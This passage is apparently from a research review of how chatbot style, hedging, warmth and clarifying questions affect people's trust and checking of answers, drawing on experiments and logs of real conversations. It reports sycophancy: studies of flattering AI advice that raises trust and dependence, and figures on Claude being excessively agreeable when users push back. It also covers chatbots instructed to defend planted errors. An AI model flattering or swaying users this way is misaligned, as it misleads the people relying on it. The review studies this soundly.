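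Explaining the payment rule only once had no clear effect on how often people declined, but repeating it with every question led people with AI to decline about six more questions in every 100. Payment also raised the share of questions they got right by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments. Where people had to request the advice, payment led them to request it slightly less often, for 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.3 to 5.4.

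The researchers had expected access to AI to weaken the effect of payment on whether participants declined, but found no sign of this. Participants could be more cautious when mistakes cost them money, even when they had a fluent answer. The sums were small, and larger ones might have had more effect. The effect of payment is a reason for caution about the experiments on hedges and clarifying questions, in which a wrong decision usually cost participants nothing.

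### False health advice in a conversational style

People find false information more credible when a chatbot delivers it in a more conversational style. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new health assistant. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, each participant sent the assistant one of a set of sample questions and received false information in reply. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

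The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was and how people could verify its answer. One version offered no verification, and another showed a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third made people click a verification button before continuing, and a fourth made the button optional. Combining the two conversational styles with the four versions gave eight groups of about 60 people each.

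The more conversational assistant earned more trust. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that the conversational style seemed to suppress people's belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, they instead emphasized the feeling of dealing with a social being. The reason for the effect is therefore less certain than the effect itself. Neither the journal abstract nor McVerry's article gives the effect's size, so it can't be compared with the effect of a hedge.

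The warning icon did not reduce trust, and the buttons reduced it only among people who clicked them. Nearly half of those who had the option chose to verify. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the drop in their trust can't be credited entirely to the button. The required button avoids this problem, but McVerry reports the drop for both buttons together. The experiment also included no true health information, so it couldn't show whether the buttons helped people to separate true claims from false ones or just made them doubt everything.

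### Warmth when people can check

For most people, whether a chatbot's answer is right has little effect on whether they check it. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. A chatbot gave them right answers to three of the questions and wrong answers to the other three. Participants could use search engines or other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

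Most people checked either every answer or none. Of the 199, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking, and people who trusted chatbots more checked less. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on checking (p = 0.92), but people checked more when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot. More trusting people also got more questions right when the chatbot was right and fewer when it was wrong.

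The researchers describe this trust as an attitude that people brought to the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who had just accepted six answers without checking might report more trust to justify that choice. The chatbot also gave people little help in deciding which answers to check. A well-placed hedge might have helped, since people in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues reported searching more after hedged answers.

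People who checked by opening ordinary web pages were no more accurate, while those who consulted other AI sources were slightly more accurate. The researchers had taken the wrong options from misleading search results, so the web page result may reflect their questions more than web search in general.

Half the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended by offering to explore the topic further. Warmth did not clearly change how much people checked, but the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (95% confidence interval roughly 1.1 to 3.9, p = 0.03).

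The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance. However, the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though there it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers in general, much as clarifying questions did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Warmth also didn't clearly reduce the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong.

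A smaller experiment found no effect of a friendly style on trust or reliance. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, had 57 people read a conversation about coffee and heart health with either a friendly or a scientific assistant. One of the assistant's three replies contained an error, which people could discover by following the links. Two-thirds of the participants clicked no links. Those with the friendly assistant returned to the page of sources more often, but four people in the study opened it more than 20 times each, which makes the averages unstable. With so few participants, Degachi and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect on reliance. They also compared friendliness with scientific language, which may itself have earned trust.

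### References to a person's background

Tailoring an explanation to someone's background can make a chatbot less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants read the experts' case for the budget and made a decision. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again.

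The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but the researchers varied how it presented them. Its replies were either warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, or neutral. They also came with or without analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. The neutral assistant without personal analogies reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal analogies made the reduction about 7 points smaller on a scale from 0 to 100. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as with neither.

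None of this clearly changed what people decided. With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. Trust ratings did not differ significantly either.

The drop in persuasion is uncertain because the effects of warmth and personal references alone were smaller than the study could reliably detect. They also lost significance when Yazan and colleagues controlled for the length and readability of the replies, which had changed with the style. The large shift against the experts is clearer, but the study had no group that reconsidered the decision without talking to an assistant, so some people might have switched anyway. The budget also had no correct answer, so the shift is evidence of influence rather than overreliance.

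Personalisation may work differently when it changes the advice itself. The flood-barrier assistant changed only how it explained fixed arguments, whereas the chatbot in the clarifying-question experiment based its recommendations on what people had said they wanted.

### Human-like traits and flattery

Warmth makes a chatbot seem more human, but seeming competent matters much more for trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people talked to Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the model had instructions to combine low, medium or high warmth with low, medium or high competence. The other 57 met different levels of two kinds of empathy: recognizing what a person feels and sharing the feeling. The table shows how much ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7,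 rose from the lowest level to the highest.

| Trait | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | 2.31 |
| Recognizing feelings | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Sharing feelings | 0.49 | No significant effect |

Much of the effect of competence was probably justified, since a model told to be less capable gives worse answers. The half-point gain from recognizing feelings is more relevant to clarifying questions, which can also make a chatbot seem attentive to what a person needs. But Kadambi and colleagues collected only ratings, mostly from people of student age, and didn't test whether anyone accepted wrong information.

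Flattery also raises trust in chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two experiments in which 1,604 people read or received advice about a conflict with someone. One model treated the person's behaviour as justified and the other treated it as wrong. People rated the first model 6% to 8% higher for reliability and capability, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They also judged their own behaviour more favourably after its advice, by 2.04 points on a 7-point scale when they imagined themselves in a written scenario and by 1.04 points when they discussed a conflict of their own.

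In the written scenarios, an online community had judged that the person was in the wrong, so the model that people trusted more was the one that contradicted this consensus. A friendlier tone did not change how right people thought they were. However, there was no neutral model for comparison, so part of the gap in trust may come from people trusting a critical model less. The discussion experiment by Song and colleagues suggests this, because disagreement lowered trust in that experiment but agreement did not raise it.

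### How these effects compare with those of wording

The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues provides the clearest comparison, since it tested the effects of both AI access and hedging on the same questions. When the AI was wrong, access to its unhedged answers lowered people's accuracy by about 32 percentage points, and first-person hedges restored about 15 of those points, slightly less than half.

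Three experiments measured how often people accepted a wrong answer, so their results can be roughly compared as odds. If a share P of people accept the wrong answer, the odds of acceptance are P/(1 − P). For example, clarifying questions raised acceptance of faulty answers from 39% to 52%, so the odds rose from 0.64 to 1.08, a factor of about 1.7.

| Change | Odds of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|
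| Unhedged AI answer instead of no AI (Kim and colleagues) | 3.7 times as high |
| Warm instead of neutral chatbot (*The Decision to Verify*) | 2.1 times as high |
| Two clarifying questions instead of none (Zheng and colleagues) | 1.7 times as high |
| First-person hedges instead of none (Kim and colleagues) | 0.54 times as high |

In the first row, the figure for people without AI is how often they reached the same wrong answer by themselves. Hedges, questions and warmth appear to have effects of similar strength, though in the opposite direction for hedges. The order of the middle two rows means little, because the figure for warmth is imprecise and comes from a model that adjusts for differences between people, which tends to make such ratios larger. The tasks also differed, ranging from multiple-choice factual questions to advice about a smart lock.

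People in the medical experiment had to answer yes or no, so it has no equivalent to the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers. The results on flattery and human-like traits don't fit in the table either, because they are about trust and people's opinions of themselves.

### Cues that come with hedges and questions

In real products, several of these cues appear together with hedges and questions. In the two experiments by Yazan's group, people rated even the neutral chatbots as fairly warm, at 4.5 and 4.8 out of 7, so users usually see hedges and questions in friendly replies. ChatGPT and Claude can also store details about a user and refer to them later.

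| Cue | How it comes with a hedge or question | A comparison that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Having an answer at all | "I'm not sure, but it's a Fiat 500" still supplies one | A hedged answer against a plain "I don't know" |
| Warmth | Praise or a greeting may come before a question | The same question in a warm and a neutral tone |
| A human-like voice | "I'm not sure" uses the first person | First-person against impersonal hedges |
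| A longer conversation | A clarifying question adds at least one turn | An extra turn that asks nothing about the user's needs |
| Personal context | The answer may mention what the user said | The same personal details with and without a question |

The first row matters most for chatbots that hedge instead of declining to answer. A hedge makes users less likely to accept a wrong answer, but they can still accept it. If access to an answer stops people from saying "I don't know", declining might prevent errors that hedging would not.

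Kim and colleagues made the comparison in the third row and found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. Tone is a bigger problem for studies of ordinary conversations, where a chatbot may be friendlier when it asks a question than when it answers directly. Some of the extra trust after a question could come from that friendlier tone. With hedges, the error would go the other way, because a friendly tone could raise trust and hide some of the caution the hedge caused.

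## What records of real conversations show

In most of the experiments on reliance, researchers controlled the wording of the answers and knew which ones were wrong. Records of real conversations show what people do with ordinary answers to their own questions. But these records rarely show whether an answer was right, so they are better evidence of how often users question a chatbot than of how often they overrely on it.

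### How often users question an answer

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations came from two collections, ShareChat and WildChat. ShareChat contains chats that users had made public, and the researchers used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains chats with ChatGPT that users had agreed to share for research.

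A language model sorted the users' messages into four groups. Suppose the chatbot has just said that the Model A lock will arrive within a week:

- **Checking** means asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Where does it say that?"
- **Challenging** means disputing the answer or offering a correction, as in "The shop says two weeks."
- **Accepting** means carrying on without doing either, as in "How do I fit it?"
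- The remaining messages didn't respond to a checkable claim or recommendation, and the researchers set them aside.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the 368,644 answers that remained. A human reviewer who labeled a sample without seeing the model's labels agreed with 92% of its "challenge" labels, 89% of its "check" labels and 81% of its "acceptance" labels. Nobody estimated how many checks and challenges the model had missed, so the true rate could be somewhat different.

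In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned 71% or more of the answers. That tenth included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. Writing tasks can still produce claims that need checking. *WildClaims* (2025) estimated that 18% to 51% of 3,000 WildChat conversations contained such claims, often when the user had asked for creative writing or editing rather than information.

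After questioning one answer, users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next than after accepting one. Most of this gap came from differences between conversations. When Biswas and Lin compared turns within a conversation, the estimates ranged from slightly below zero to about 8 points. Doubting one answer therefore doesn't seem to make users much warier of the next.

### Whether hedges go with more checking

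Users questioned hedged answers only slightly more often than others. The table compares answers with and without each feature, adjusting for topic, model, length and position in the conversation. A value of 1.10 for checking means that if users check 10 answers without the feature for every 70 they accept, they check 11 with it for every 70 accepted.

| Feature of the answer | Checks relative to acceptances | Challenges relative to acceptances |
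|---|---|---|
| Expression of doubt | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | No clear difference | 1.08 |
| Mention of research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Only 1.3% of answers included a web address, so the figures for web addresses come from a simpler model. By comparison, 31.9% of answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority. The association between links and scrutiny may arise because a user who keeps asking for evidence is more likely to receive a link.

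The small figures for doubt may partly result from how the researchers detected it. They searched for phrases such as "may be" anywhere in an answer, so they counted more than explicit hedges like "I'm not sure, but". A reviewer checked about 20 of the flagged answers and agreed with 72% of the flags.

The association also varied by topic. When users were seeking information, expressions of doubt were associated with 0.7 percentage points more checking and 1.0 points more challenging. In technical help, they were associated with 1.3 points more checking but 2.9 points fewer challenges, so overall, users seeking technical help questioned hedged answers less often. In practical guidance, expressions of doubt had no clear association with either. The user's first request and how far the conversation had gone predicted the user's response better than any of these features, but neither predicted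 it well.

### What a conversation log leaves out

Suppose a chatbot writes, "I'm not sure, but the Model A lock should arrive in time," and the user never replies. The user may have ordered the lock, found the real delivery date on the shop's website or given up on the chatbot. Biswas and Lin excluded unanswered messages for this reason. But a user who looks up the date, finds that it suits them and asks how to fit the lock still counts as accepting the answer without checking it.

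Users also have reasons to stay silent about answers they know are poor. In the interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), several of the 16 participants described accepting a weak reply and fixing it themselves because that was faster than writing another prompt. Some inexperienced users gave up because they didn't know they could give feedback. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 programming sessions, but its records don't include problems that developers worked around without comment.

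According to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), WildChat users couldn't create accounts, so researchers can't tell whether someone came back later to report a problem with an earlier answer.

Even when users visibly check an answer, it is hard to tell whether a hedge prompted them, because chatbots may hedge more on hard questions. Suppose users check 30% of answers to hard questions and 10% of answers to easy ones, whether or not the chatbot hedges. The chatbot answers 100 questions of each kind, hedging on 50 of the hard ones and 10 of the easy ones. Users then check 16 of the 60 hedged answers (27%) and 24 of the 140 unhedged ones (17%), so hedges seem to encourage checking even though they have no effect.

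Adjusting for topic removes only part of this problem, since one technical question can be much harder than another. The bias can also go the other way. If a hedge sends users to a search engine instead of back to the chatbot, the chatbot's log won't show that they checked.

### Recording actions as well as messages

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded much of what a conversation log leaves out. A browser extension logged how 77 people scrolled, clicked, typed, copied, pasted and switched windows while they worked with a chatbot. The researchers had planted errors in its answers to three tasks:

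1. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot defended a wrong ranking, claiming, for example, that matches were crucial on the moon. Overreliance was how much worse people's rankings were with the chatbot than without it.
2. They summarised a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's summary contained 11 errors, and overreliance was the share that people kept.
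3. They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave 20 pieces of false information, such as wrong admission prices, and the researchers again counted how many people kept.

The researchers divided each recording into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and had software group similar segments. They then looked for groups that came mainly from people who had relied on the chatbot too much, or mainly from people who hadn't.

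| Behaviour | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted 1 to 3 times, sometimes editing afterwards |
| Reading the task (article and trip) | No such pattern | Read the task closely near the start |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |
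| Editing (article) | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No such pattern |

This study falls between a laboratory experiment and a record of real use. The researchers knew what the errors were, so they could measure overreliance directly, while participants worked on their own computers, wrote their own prompts and decided when to search the web. But participants had only 15 minutes for each task and had to use the chatbot, so some of the copying may have been a response to time pressure.

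The copying pattern is also partly circular, because anyone who pastes a paragraph without editing it keeps its errors. Whether people read the task first is more informative, because they do so before deciding whether to accept an answer. But those who read it may have been more motivated, so the result doesn't show that making people read the task would reduce their errors.

Only nine people showed the hesitation pattern, but it matters most for interpreting conversation logs. One of them asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" These people tended to end up with the chatbot's wrong ranking, even though a question like that would look like healthy scrutiny in a log. One said of a disagreement with the chatbot that "it convinced me". So a count of checks and challenges can overstate how well users protect themselves, at least when they check by asking the same chatbot. However, Liu and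 colleagues had told the chatbot to stand by its errors, and an ordinary one might have corrected itself.

An ordinary chatbot might also back down when it is right. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was excessively agreeable in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't, according to an automated classifier. This suggests that some users who challenge a chatbot get agreement instead of a better answer, but it doesn't prove that pushback caused the difference.

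### What laboratories' own records add

Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026) has the most direct figures on how often users verify answers. Anthropic used a model to look for signs of careful use in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January, each with several exchanges. The table separates conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

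| What users did | All conversations | With an artifact | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked important facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Noticed missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

These figures are shares of whole conversations rather than single answers, and they cover narrower kinds of scrutiny, so they don't show that Claude's users are less careful than the users Biswas and Lin studied. The lower rates for artifacts may mean that people trust work that looks finished. But Anthropic points out that factual precision may matter less in such tasks, and that users may test a program outside the chat.

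Programming records offer a rare chance to compare users' acceptance of an AI's work with its quality. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, linked to the code that developers ended up saving. Users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent, or reported a failure, in about half of all turns. That is well above the rate for ordinary chatbots, perhaps because programmers can run the code and see it fail.

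Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote virtually all the saved code, and 55.9% in sessions where they shared the work. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. Their security scan makes the first explanation less convincing, because code saved in the agent-written sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities per line as code saved in the shared ones. However, the projects may have differed, and security is only one part of quality.

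People can approve fewer of an AI agent's actions and still oversee it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt it more often when something looks wrong.

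Users' ratings are a poor substitute for evidence that they checked a chatbot's answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. In some of these, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged, and a few later regretted it. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Training a chatbot on such ratings could reward answers that encourage people to rely on its judgment instead of their own.

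### Where the records and the experiments agree and clash

Experimental evidence and records of real chats both suggest that whether people check a chatbot's answers depends heavily on the person and the task. In *The Decision to Verify*, most people checked every answer or none, and in real chats scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. But the chat records don't show whether that scrutiny came from a sceptical user or a difficult subject, so they support the experimental finding only loosely.

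Hedges also went with more checking in both the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues and real chats, but the increase was much larger in the experiment. The share of people in the experiment who reported searching the internet rose by 11 percentage points when an answer had a first-person hedge. In real chats, the increase in checking was around one point for most topics. These results are compatible because the experiment counted searches outside the chatbot, while the chat logs showed only questions to it. The experiment's hedges were also more prominent because they came at the start of the answer.

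The results on visible reasoning are harder to reconcile. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a diagram of the model's reasoning checked outside sources less. Users challenged answers that showed reasoning more often than other answers in ShareChat, but less often in WildChat. Neither result refutes the experiment, because it used a diagram with percentages rather than a model's written reasoning, and the two collections differ in their users, models and formats.

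None of these records tests the finding that clarifying questions make people accept more errors. Biswas and Lin studied replies to claims and recommendations, so they did not analyze users' answers to questions such as "Would you rather fit the lock yourself?" Researchers could compare how users treat recommendations that follow such questions with how they treat those given straight away. But if chatbots ask more often when a request is unclear, that comparison would have the same weakness as the one for hedges.
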